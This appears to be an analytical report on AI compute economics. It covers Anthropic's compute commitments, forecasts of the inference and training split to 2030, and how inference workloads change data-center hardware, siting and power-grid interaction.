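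News reports give very different totals for those contracts because Anthropic's October filing left the total blank, and journalists included different parts when they added it up themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic gave its own total a week after the first filing, and *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a slightly higher one from the final prospectus.

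| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Purchases from cloud companies |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026–2027, plus $125–150 billion starting in 2028–2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus leased chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, from the November 2 filing | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |
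| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, from the final prospectus | The same, updated |

Forlini reports $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners set up and manage data centers and Anthropic leases the compute. Kahn probably got the larger total, $750 billion, by adding that rent and the upper figure of $150 billion for later agreements to the $475 billion. Google's contract grew by $6.8 billion between the two filings, but that explains only a small part of the remaining gap of about $145 billion. The company's own total of $900.9 billion is the best one to use.

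Anthropic must pay only about $70.7 billion of this within 12 months of the end of September 2026. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), which uses the slightly lower total, $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045.

Even the first year's payments are slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. From October 2027 through 2030, payments will average around $116 billion a year. If Anthropic keeps spending 58% of its revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it will need revenue of about $200 billion a year in that period, three times its current rate.

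Anthropic's customers have committed to very little future spending. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, in June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 1% of its compute commitments. The company has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

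However, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It raised about $79 billion before fees by selling shares in November, and it planned to sell another $26 billion privately to chip and technology companies. Together, these sums would cover more than half of what it owes through 2030.

Some large contracts are also fairly easy to leave. Anthropic's May 2026 contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, lets either side withdraw with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. Later deals raised the SpaceX total to as much as $120.5 billion, but they may not have the same terms. SpaceX could also use the clause to take the chips back during a shortage, which could hurt Anthropic.

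### If demand falls

A lab can partly offset the risk of buying too many chips by using any spare ones for research. It would give up almost nothing by doing so, and most of the chips are suitable for at least some research. But the lab still has to pay for the spare chips.

Suppose a lab has revenue of $100 billion a year, $60 billion of fixed compute costs and $30 billion of other costs. It divides its chips evenly between customers and research. Then demand falls by 40%:

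- Serving now needs 30% of the chips instead of 50%.
- Research gets 70%, an increase of two-fifths.
- Revenue falls to $60 billion, so a profit of $10 billion becomes a loss of $30 billion a year.

With $90 billion in the bank, the lab could continue for three years. That may be a good use of the money if customers left because a competitor had a better model, since the extra research could win them back. The research would help much less if businesses had found that they needed less AI, and investors might then stop funding the lab just as it needed the money. Extra chips are also less useful if the lab has too few good experiments to run on them, although agents that do research may ease that constraint.

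The argument fails if prices fall instead of usage. Suppose customers keep sending the same number of tokens but pay 40% less for them. The lab has the same $30 billion loss, but no chips are freed because it needs all of them to serve the same requests. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may have to reduce prices, and it had already made some cuts by the third quarter.

A lab that overestimates demand can use its spare chips for research, which reduces the cost of the mistake but doesn't make the contracts safe. This option is worth most to a lab that has plenty of cash and has lost customers only temporarily.

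### Whether serving customers slows research

A lab can't get more chips immediately, so a sudden rise in demand can slow its research, as it did at OpenAI in March 2025. More money may not fix the shortage quickly. Greg Brockman said in an April 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI did not have enough compute and was constantly looking for more.

The opposing view is that customers pay for research. Brockman described OpenAI's business as buying, renting and building compute and reselling it at a margin, and said the company should expand that business as long as the margin is positive. OpenAI calls the result a "flywheel", in which more compute leads to better products, more revenue and then more compute.

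Research compute can grow even as serving takes a larger share, provided total compute grows fast enough. OpenAI's serving share of compute spending nearly doubled in 2025, to about half. Keeping R&D compute spending level required total compute spending to grow by about 50%. The total grew about 2.4-fold, so R&D compute spending rose too.

Investors, rather than customers, must have paid for much of the increase, because OpenAI's revenue after inference costs did not cover its R&D in 2025. They may have invested partly because the number of customers was growing. Without those customers, OpenAI could have used more of its existing chips for research but might have raised less money for new ones.

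How much research a lab can fund from customer revenue depends on its margin on serving those customers. During the GPT-5 period, OpenAI had $2 billion left for every $4 billion it spent on inference. Before other costs, the money left from each chip-hour of serving could therefore pay for about half a chip-hour of research at the same price. On Kahn's figures, the money Anthropic had left from each chip-hour of serving in the first half of 2026 could pay for nearly six chip-hours of research. Anthropic's compute spending on everything except serving rose about fivefold from a year earlier, to $6.5 billion, while serving's share of its total compute spending fell.

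The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests that customers speed up research over a year or more, at least at a lab with high margins. Research can still lose chips for weeks or months when demand jumps, because the lab needs time to turn the new revenue into capacity. A lab with low margins that gains customers depends on investors to help pay for research, while a competitor such as Google can use money from its other businesses.

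## Forecasts to 2030

In most published forecasts, inference takes a larger share of AI compute by 2030, usually 60% or more. OpenAI, however, has planned to spend about two-thirds of its compute budget through 2030 on R&D.

### How growth rates move the share

Inference gains share only when it grows faster than training. Let s be its share at the start, and let g be its yearly growth factor divided by training's. After n years:

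inference ÷ training = s ÷ (1 − s) × gⁿ

If training and inference use equal amounts of compute in 2026, and inference then grows 3.5-fold a year while training grows 3-fold, the ratio of inference to training rises by a factor of 1.17 each year. By 2030, inference would use 1.85 times as much compute as training and account for 65% of the total. Training compute would still grow 81-fold over those four years.

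| Inference's growth factor ÷ training's | Inference share in 2030, from 50% in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% |
| 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.10 | 59% |
| 1.17 | 65% |
| 1.25 | 71% |
| 1.41 | 80% |

The starting share affects the forecast about as much as the growth rates do. With g at 1.17, a 40% share in 2026 becomes 55% in 2030, and a 60% share becomes 74%.

The chief executive of Lenovo, a server maker, has forecast the split in the last row, 80% inference and 20% training. Reaching it by 2030 from an even split would require inference to outgrow training by much more than market researchers expect. Their yearly figures imply a g between 1.11 and 1.17.

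### Forecasts for the industry

McKinsey expects data-center capacity for inference to grow 35% a year, from 20.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 93.3 in 2030. It expects training to grow 22% a year, from 23.1 gigawatts to 62.2. Inference's share would rise from 47.5% to 60%. McKinsey says inference will pass training "by 2030", but at constant growth rates it would do so around 2026.

McKinsey also warns that growth could slow to between 4% and 7% a year, because chips and models are becoming more efficient and permits and grid connections take a long time. If only inference slowed that much, its share would fall to about 30% by 2030. But the permit and grid delays would slow training too, so the share might change much less.

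Futurum Group forecasts that spending in 2030 will be $106.8 billion on managed inference and $42.2 billion on training, which would give inference 71.7% of the total. According to Liu and colleagues, Gartner expects inference to rise from 55% of spending on rented AI infrastructure in 2026 to 59% in 2027. Three more years at that pace would bring it to about 70%, close to Futurum's figure. Neither forecast covers the training that large companies do on their own chips.

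ABI Research's *Inside the Fast-Rising AI Inference Market* (2026) gives the latest crossover date, with inference overtaking training in 2033. ABI expects inference to use 2 gigawatts in 2026 and 46 gigawatts in 2035, with writing code taking more than half of the 2035 total. That is growth of about 42% a year, faster than McKinsey's 35%, so the late date reflects ABI's very low starting point rather than slow growth. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about half of it for serving, so ABI's 2 gigawatts must leave out most of what the big labs run.

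| Source | Unit and scope | Method | Forecast | Author's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Gigawatts of data-center demand worldwide | Demand model | 60% inference in 2030 | Consulting |
| Futurum Group | Dollars spent on managed AI platforms | Market model, base case | 71.7% inference in 2030 | Research and marketing for technology vendors |
| Gartner | Dollars spent on rented AI cloud infrastructure | Market forecast | 59% inference in 2027 | Research and advice for businesses |
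| JLL | Data-center workloads | Industry outlook | Inference could overtake training in 2027 | Property services, including data centers |
| ABI Research | Gigawatts for AI work in the cloud | Forecast by type of workload | Inference overtakes training in 2033 | Advice for AI suppliers and cloud companies |

All five firms sell research or services to companies investing in data centers or AI products. That gives them some reason to predict growth, but less reason to favor inference over training. Lenovo has a more direct interest in favoring inference, because many more companies buy servers to run models than to train frontier ones.

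### Epoch AI's projection and the 5% figure

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives 2.5% as the fraction of the world's installed AI capacity that one frontier training run uses while it is under way. Some press summaries say that Epoch AI expects training to stay near 5% of AI compute, but that figure probably describes a single training run, and the 2.5% is the closest figure in the report.

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, also concludes that training will keep a substantial share of AI capacity. It projects more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run that year will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, and the report expects several companies to have runs of up to 5 gigawatts at once. One 5-gigawatt run would use 5% of 100 gigawatts, and five would use a quarter, not counting experiments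 and smaller models.

*AI in 2030* projects that frontier labs will increase both training and inference compute 4- to 5-fold a year. If both grew at the same rate, the split would stay the same, but different rates within that range could change it substantially. Four years of 5-fold annual growth in inference and 4-fold annual growth in training would turn an even split into 71% inference, while the reverse would reduce inference to 29%. Google DeepMind commissioned the study from Epoch AI, which says the conclusions are its own.

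The compute used in the largest training runs can't grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever. If it grows 4- to 5-fold a year from 2025, without longer runs or better utilization, while installed capacity grows 3-fold a year, one run's share of capacity would rise from 2.5% to between 11% and 32% by 2030. *AI in 2030* assumed that capacity would grow only 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, 5-fold annual growth in the largest runs would require more than all the chips in the world by 2030.

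### OpenAI's spending plan

Early in 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reported that nearly $440 billion of that was for training, which leaves about $225 billion, or 34%, for running the models. A Reuters report carried by CGTN (2026) put OpenAI's target for total compute spending at roughly $600 billion.

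The training figure seems to cover all R&D compute. The Decoder gives $32 billion for 2026 and about $65 billion for 2027. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, a news summary, gives $121 billion for "AI research" in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less than $100 billion in 2030. (It prints "million" for 2030 but must mean "billion".) The figures for the five years total about $440 billion, so both reports probably describe the same forecast.

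OpenAI's revenue and margin forecasts give a rough idea of what serving would cost each year. The company expected gross margins of 52% to 67%, so direct costs would be 33% to 48% of revenue. If those costs are all compute:

| Year | Revenue | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | $32 billion | $10–14 billion | 24–31% |
| 2027 | $62 billion | $65 billion | $20–30 billion | 24–31% |
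| 2030 | $280 billion | Just under $100 billion | $92–134 billion | 48–57% |

As a check, if revenue grows at a constant rate from 2027 to 2030 and the margin rises steadily from 52% to 67%, serving costs total about $238 billion over the five years, within 6% of the plan's $225 billion.

OpenAI therefore seems to have planned for serving's share to fall from about half in 2025 to under a third, and to recover only by 2030. It may already have departed from that plan, because its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026, so serving probably takes more than the table shows. At Anthropic, however, serving's share fell from about 40% of compute spending in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026.

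The recovery in serving's share in 2030 depends partly on OpenAI cutting its R&D compute by more than $20 billion that year. In the same forecast, the company goes from burning $51 billion in 2029 to generating $39 billion in 2030, and the cut would supply about a quarter of that improvement. A company raising money has good reason to show investors a profitable final year. If competitors were still increasing their research in 2030, OpenAI might well put off the cut, and serving's share would stay lower.

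### Research by AI systems

Automated research could take a large share of the labs' future chips. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as saying that "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, estimates how the leading company would divide its compute in 2027:

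- 35% for experiments;
- 20% for writing synthetic data;
- 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers themselves;
- about 20% each for training runs and outside customers.

Serving would then be only 20% of the total. Inference, including the synthetic data and the AI researchers, would be 45% to 50%, plus any rollouts. The compute for customers would still be more than 20 times what it was in 2024.

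Running the AI researchers takes so little of this budget because each one can start experiments that use far more compute than its own reasoning. This is plausible, since agents in *RSI Arena* had compute for experiments worth about ten times their inference allowance. The 20% for customers is harder to believe. Sales to customers now pay for much of Anthropic's research, so a lab that cut its share of compute for customers this far would need to charge very high prices or have investors willing to wait a long time for returns.

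Labs could also lower the industry's inference share by acquiring a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of AI compute and grow 4-fold a year while the world's total grows 3-fold. They would have about 80% within five years. If the two labs used 40% of their compute for inference and everyone else used 60%, the industry's inference share would drop from 56% to 44%, even though no company had changed how it divides its chips.

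In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, faster than the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The two labs probably can't sustain these rates for five years. Epoch AI points out that once they use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining 4-fold growth after that would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

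Larger reinforcement learning runs would raise inference's share of all operations but leave fewer chips for serving customers. Weaker demand would probably lower the share of compute used for serving at first, as labs moved spare chips to research. But if investors then lost confidence, labs might cut their most expensive training runs and rely on the models they already had. *AI in 2030* describes such a slump, in which progress stalls and most of the returns come from serving models not much better than today's.

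### What could speed the shift to inference

Wide use of agents is the most obvious possibility. Demand for tokens already seems to be growing about three times as fast as the capacity to serve them. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts based on training or current data-center growth could miss the effect of AI doing a large part of the world's work. It suggests tracking whether AI can do what a person does in a workday using a few million to a few tens of millions of tokens.

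At 10 million tokens per workday, a billion workdays of AI labor each day would take 10¹⁶ tokens daily, about 23 times the current world total of roughly 5 billion tokens per second. Serving capacity that grows 3.4-fold a year would take two and a half years to increase that much. This estimate depends heavily on how many tokens a workday takes. At only 1 million, demand would be just over twice the current total.

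Growth in training compute could also slow down. EPRI notes that training's share is high partly because each new generation of models takes so much more compute than the last. Suppose a lab trains one model a year and serves it the following year, using as much compute to serve it as it used to train it. If each model takes four times as much compute to train as the one before, the lab uses four times as much compute for training as for serving, so serving takes 20% of the total. If each model takes only twice as much, serving takes 33%, and if training compute stops growing, it takes 50%. Inference's share therefore rises as training growth slows, even if customers use each model no more heavily relative to its training compute.

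Training runs may soon stop getting longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. A lab that trains for longer risks finishing behind a competitor that started later with better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and a third of that growth (in logarithmic terms) disappears, the rate falls to about 2.7-fold. Labs could make up the difference by using more chips at once, which would raise training's share of chips.

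### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of the industry's inference share are hard to disprove because no one measures the actual share. Rodrigo Liang's prediction of an even split in 2025 is consistent with most estimates for that year. Deloitte's forecast of two-thirds for 2026 is higher than Gartner's and TrendForce's figures, but the firms count different things.

Forecasts of total demand are easier to check, and some were much too low. BCG Henderson Institute's *Computing Power Lessons* (2024) projected that generative AI would need only about 34% of the world's data-center AI computing supply by 2028, even with optimistic assumptions about demand, and considered a lasting shortage far from certain. By the end of 2025, five labs alone had around 38% of the AI compute in operation, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. In 2026 the labs rationed their products, and GPU rental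 prices had risen about 30% by May.

Epoch AI's forecasts of total supply have been more accurate, though also too cautious. *AI in 2030* assumed 2.3-fold growth in the world's AI compute, but Epoch later estimated that it tripled in 2025. According to Stewart, capital spending by the largest cloud companies has followed Epoch's earlier projection.

OpenAI's forecasts have been poor guides to its costs, even though it can see its own accounts. For 2025, it came within $100 million of its revenue forecast but earned a gross margin of 33% instead of the 46% it had aimed for. Serving customers therefore cost about 24% more than planned for the same revenue, partly because OpenAI had to buy expensive compute at short notice. Its forecasts of later cash burn changed even more within about a year:

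| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in late 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $8 billion | $17 billion | $25 billion |
| 2027 | $20 billion | $35 billion | $57 billion |
| 2028 | $11 billion | $47 billion | $85 billion |

The Decoder's figures for 2030 hardly changed, with positive cash flow of $38 billion to $41 billion in all three versions. OpenAI kept raising its projected spending before 2030 while barely changing the result for that year, which is another reason to doubt the plan's last year.

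### Which forecasts deserve weight

McKinsey's forecast is the most useful for the whole industry, because it covers all data centers and gives separate growth rates for training and inference. Futurum's and Gartner's forecasts are better evidence about companies that buy AI services than about the labs. ABI's 2033 date is weak evidence about the world's chips, because it covers so few of them. For the 80% forecast to be right, inference would have to outgrow training by far more than any of these firms expects.

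If inference has between 45% and 60% of AI compute in 2026 and its share grows at the rates McKinsey, Futurum and Gartner imply, it will have between 55% and 75% in 2030. This range assumes that the leading labs don't take over most of the world's chips. At those labs, inference could easily stay below half of compute until late in the decade. OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's 2026 results both support this, and they are better evidence about the labs than industry forecasts are, because these companies decide how to use their own chips.

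## What more inference changes in data centers

As inference takes a larger share of AI compute, data centers need more ordinary processors and a wider mix of AI chips. Fewer data centers need a network that can join tens of thousands of chips into one machine, and owners can choose more freely where to build. Yet in 2026 OpenAI was still planning a site of more than 3 gigawatts.

### One large job or many small ones

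A pretraining run is one job that can use 100,000 chips or more, which combine their results at every step. Serving a model consists of many separate jobs. The operator loads a copy of the model onto each group of chips, and each copy answers different users.

| | Large pretraining run | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that work in step | All of them | Those running one copy of the model, from one to a few hundred |
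| Network | Fast links across the whole cluster | Fast links within each group, ordinary ones between groups |
| Memory | Fast and large on every chip | Depends on the length of requests and the number of users |
| Ordinary processors | Relatively few | More, especially for agents |
| When a chip fails | The whole run stops and restarts | One copy stops and the others take its users |
| Load over the day | Steady on average, with swings every few seconds | Rises and falls with use |

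Every training step waits for the slowest GPU, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains, so one overheating chip can slow an entire run. Such faults can cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Even rare faults matter in large runs. If each GPU has a one-in-a-million chance of being slow in a given step, a run on 100,000 GPUs has at least one slow GPU in about 10% of its steps. With a chance of one in 100,000, that share rises to 63%.

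Developers regularly save the state of a pretraining run, so Deloitte overstates the risk when it writes that a failed component could destroy all the work done so far. With a save every 30 minutes, a failure in a run on 100,000 GPUs wastes about 25,000 GPU-hours on average, plus the time to restart. In a serving cluster of the same size, the failure of a 72-GPU rack removes 0.07% of capacity and interrupts only that rack's requests.

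A chip supplier can therefore sell equipment for inference without knowing how to connect tens of thousands of chips. Liu and colleagues add that customers can try an unfamiliar chip on a small part of their traffic, whereas a bad choice of chip could waste an entire training run.

Memory needs vary more in inference than in training. For a model with 70 billion parameters on one H100, Liu and colleagues estimate that each output token takes about 21 milliseconds for reading the parameters and only about 0.07 milliseconds for arithmetic. A site that runs long agent sessions may need chips with a lot of memory to hold the caches, while a site that mostly processes documents can use chips with fast arithmetic and cheaper memory.

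Serving also leaves chips idle when users are asleep, as DeepSeek's daily figures showed, and good scheduling can recover some of that time. China Mobile runs an inference cluster of about 10,000 Chinese-made chips in Gansu, an inland province. The company reported that software changes raised the cluster's utilization from 67% to more than 90%, according to Liu and colleagues. Utilization here probably means the share of chips in use, since serving rarely reaches 90% of a chip's rated speed.

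### More ordinary processors

AI servers also contain central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that prepare data and direct the GPUs. Agents give the CPUs extra work, such as running code, searching files and querying databases.

Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, said in April 2026 that data centers typically have seven or eight GPUs per CPU for training and three or four for inference (Oreskovic, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip Bu Tan crushed Wall Street targets*). He said agents could bring the ratio to one to one or even reverse it. At those ratios, a site with 100,000 GPUs would need roughly 13,000 CPUs for training and 25,000 to 33,000 for inference, and could need 100,000 or more for agents.

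These are rough numbers from a company that sells CPUs. On the same earnings call, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the ratio for inference "used to be 1:8, and now it's 1:4", The Stack reports. Tan was describing a change over time, while Zinsner was comparing two kinds of work. In their prepared remarks, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), Tan and Zinsner said only that the ratio was "moving back towards the CPU".

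Measurements of AI agents support a shift toward more CPU capacity. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) timed five kinds of agent on two machines. On the machine with the faster GPU, searching a document collection on the CPU took up to 89% of the total time for one workload. A faster GPU shortens the model's part of a task, so the CPU's part becomes a larger share of the total time. But the 89% figure doesn't show how many CPUs an owner should buy, because the GPU can work on other users' requests during the search.

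Intel's data center and AI revenue rose 59% year over year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tan and Zinsner's July remarks, although higher prices also helped Intel's results. Nvidia now sells CPU-only racks alongside its GPU racks, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026).

### Separate chips for reading and writing

Reading a request depends mainly on arithmetic speed, while writing the answer depends mainly on memory speed, so a provider can use different chips for the two. On Christmas Eve 2025, Nvidia closed a deal, reportedly worth $20 billion, with Groq, a chip company whose technology speeds up the writing. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia hired much of Groq's senior staff, acquired its physical assets, and obtained a non-exclusive license to its chip designs.

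Groq's chips keep data in very fast on-chip memory, but each chip has little of it. In a 2026 keynote, Jensen Huang said a Groq chip has 500 megabytes of memory and Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (Nvidia, 2026). Holding the 500 gigabytes of parameters in a model like Kimi K2.6 would take two Rubin GPUs or 1,000 Groq chips.

Nvidia combines Rubin GPUs with Groq chips. The GPUs process the input, store the cache and compute attention while the model generates output. The Groq chips do most of the remaining work for each output token. Huang said the combination could produce 1,000 tokens per second for a user, a speed Nvidia's GPU racks can't reach alone.

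Huang recommended adding Groq chips to "maybe 25%" of a data center if much of its work is coding or other high-value output, and using only Rubin systems if most of the work needs high volume instead of speed. The 25% is a seller's rule of thumb for one kind of customer. That part of the site would also contain Rubin GPUs, so the figure isn't Groq's share of the chips. Nvidia said Groq racks were in full production by August 2026.

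A data center that uses chips designed to read prompts can still be expensive or difficult to power. Deloitte describes one such product that uses cheaper memory than usual, but each rack draws 370 kilowatts, almost three times the power density of the supplier's training version.

Dividing the work this way also makes a site more sensitive to changes in demand. Suppose a provider buys 100 chips for reading and 100 for writing, which exactly matches its customers' demand. If customers send twice as much input for the same output, the reading chips can handle only half as many requests. The writing chips are then idle half the time, so the site uses only 75% of its capacity.

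### How much distance matters

Light in optical fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, so a request to a data center that far away and its reply spend about 10 milliseconds in transit. Users are less likely to notice this delay when the answer takes longer to generate.

*Exstill* (2026) estimates that a small model takes about 2 milliseconds per token on a GPU serving one conversation. At that rate, a 1,000-token agent turn takes two to three seconds, and a 15-turn customer-service case takes about half a minute. The table compares that case with a voice assistant designed to start speaking within 300 milliseconds, assuming that all 15 of the agent's turns cross the full distance.

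| Distance to the data center | Round trip | Share of the voice assistant's 300 ms | Share of the agent's 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 3% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 km | 50 ms | 17% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms | 33% | 5% |

Real cables are longer than the straight-line distance, and network equipment adds some delay. A voice service has good reason to stay on its users' continent, but an agent could still run almost anywhere. Putting the agent's tools in the same data center reduces its delay further, because only the first request and the final answer then have to travel between the user and the data center.

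Legal borders can restrict the choice of a data center's location more than distance does. Liu and colleagues note that finance and government customers often require their data to stay local. A rule that keeps hospital records in one country could exclude a data center 50 kilometers away across the border and allow one 800 kilometers away inside the country. Such rules spread inference over more countries, but all the inference within a large country can still run in one place. Customers that insist on keeping data in their own building need small installations. Deloitte puts the cost of a server with about eight GPUs at $300,000 to $500,000.

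For most other inference, access to power matters more than distance from users. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt site, excluding computers, at about $40 billion over 15 years, or about $222 million a month. If electricity costs $10 more per megawatt-hour, running the site at a full gigawatt costs an extra $7.3 million a month. One month of waiting for a grid connection therefore costs as much as 30 months of the higher electricity price. Building 1,000 kilometers farther away to get power sooner adds only 10 milliseconds to each reply.

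Grid rules may also affect the size of sites. The largest US grid operator wants new data centers of 50 megawatts or more to lose power first during shortages unless they bring their own generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. That would give owners a reason to build sites below 50 megawatts, at least for services that can't tolerate interruptions.

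### Why training makes the power supply swing

During the computing phase of a training step, a GPU draws close to its maximum power. It may draw little more than its idle power while the chips exchange results. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the two levels at 700 watts and about 100 watts for an H100. Losses in the power supply raise the difference to 667 watts at the grid. If 100,000 GPUs switch between these levels at the same time, the load rises and falls by about 67 megawatts.

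In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia examined power readings from a large training job. Most of the variation in power repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. Power plants can't follow changes this fast. According to Nvidia, they take between one and 90 minutes to respond, depending on the type of plant.

Repeated swings in power demand can also match a frequency at which part of the grid naturally oscillates, which makes the oscillation grow. Choukse and colleagues put these frequencies at less than one cycle per second for long transmission lines, 1 to 2.5 for neighboring power plants, and 7 or more for turbine shafts. They warn of damage to all of these, but the swings they measured overlap mainly with the first two ranges. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused oscillations that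 stopped only when it shut down. Its output varied by about 200 megawatts, and the power drawn by the largest training jobs could vary by more.

The paper compares three remedies:

- Software called Firefly gives a GPU extra matrix multiplications whenever its activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but it needs many CPU cores and wastes energy.
- Nvidia's newer GPUs can hold their own power above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, the job used 10.5% more energy.
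- Batteries or similar storage in each rack can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. This wastes little energy but costs more and takes up space.

A 10.5% increase in energy use would add 92 gigawatt-hours to a job that averaged 100 megawatts for a year. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining energy storage in the racks with smoothing on the GPUs, because with smoothing alone the GPUs' power could still vary by 20% of its rated level. That would not be enough for a utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

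Operators disagree about how long the GPU feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle adopted the software method described in that paper partly for this reason.

Inference doesn't create similar patterns because its chips don't work in step, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). If each of 100,000 GPUs switched between idle and full power at random, spending half its time at each, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by only about 0.1 megawatts. Real requests arrive in bursts, so the variation is larger, but the main change is the slow rise and fall over the day, which grid operators already plan for.

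### Cutting power on request

Grids are most likely to run short of power for a few hours at a time, such as on hot afternoons. A data center that can cut its load during those hours may get a connection sooner.

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a May 2025 test in Phoenix of software that reduced the power use of a 256-GPU cluster when the local grid neared its peak. Users had labeled each job by how much it could be slowed. The software paused some jobs and limited the power of others, but did not touch real-time inference. It cut the cluster's load by 25% for three hours without slowing any job beyond its limit.

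A follow-up in London used 96 newer GPUs that drew 130 kilowatts. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise request. In longer tests it held cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. The cluster ran training and inference jobs that could wait, and no live chat. Most of the people who ran both trials work for Emerald AI, which makes the software.

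Such power cuts get harder as real-time serving takes a larger share of a site's power. If serving draws half of the power and can't slow down, a 25% cut for the whole site means a 50% cut in everything else. If serving draws 75%, the operator has to stop everything else to make the same cut.

The operator could instead send users' requests to another region. Williams and colleagues limited the power of a cluster in Virginia for three hours, and about 10% of its inference traffic moved to Chicago. The average wait for the first token rose by about 30 milliseconds in Virginia, and Chicago had a brief delay while it started more GPUs. The requests came from a testing program, so the trial doesn't show how real customers would react. The method works only if the second site has spare chips.

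OpenAI has promised a far larger cut at its planned site in Georgia. The site will need about 3,200 megawatts, and under a 25-year agreement Georgia Power can ask OpenAI to reduce that by up to 1,000 megawatts (Georgia Power, 2026). OpenAI could do this by pausing only research if serving needs no more than 69% of the site's power. The full cut would be about 20,000 times as large as those in the London trials, so the trials can't show whether it will work smoothly.

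OpenAI plans similar arrangements at other US campuses it develops itself, according to *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026). OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, recalled that a year earlier a large cloud company was defending 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. He didn't think anyone was still defending that standard.

### Small sites or large ones

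Deloitte predicted that most inference in 2026 would run on expensive chips in large data centers, or on similar equipment that companies keep on their own premises, though it also expected some smaller sites near cities. It argued that long reasoning by a model can take more than 100 times the compute of a simple request, too much for the chips in phones and laptops. Some people in the industry instead expect inference to move to small sites, phones and cheap chips, which would reduce the need for giant data centers.

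What companies built and sold in 2026 supports Deloitte's view on chips. Nvidia designed its Groq racks to work beside its most expensive GPUs rather than replace them. In January, Microsoft introduced an inference chip, Maia 200. Liu and colleagues report Microsoft's claim that the chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company was using. That would reduce the cost of the same work by 23%, which is a useful saving but does not amount to a switch to cheap chips.

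Deloitte's argument is weaker on the size of sites. Heavy use of compute requires more chips, but they don't all have to be in one place. As the DeepSeek cost estimates showed, a 96-GPU cluster is enough to get much of the saving from serving many users together. The London trial's 96 GPUs drew 130 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could hold about 75 such clusters. The main reasons to build a site a hundred times larger than that are probably access to power, lower building costs and the option of training there.

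The location of spending supports Deloitte's view more clearly. Liu and colleagues report that the market research firm IDC put global spending on AI infrastructure at $89.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with 75.7% of it in the United States. If half of that money went on inference, at least 51% of inference spending was in the United States, even if all training spending was there too. AI companies have users all over the world, so they probably serve many of them from far away. But Americans may use AI more heavily, which would explain part of the concentration.

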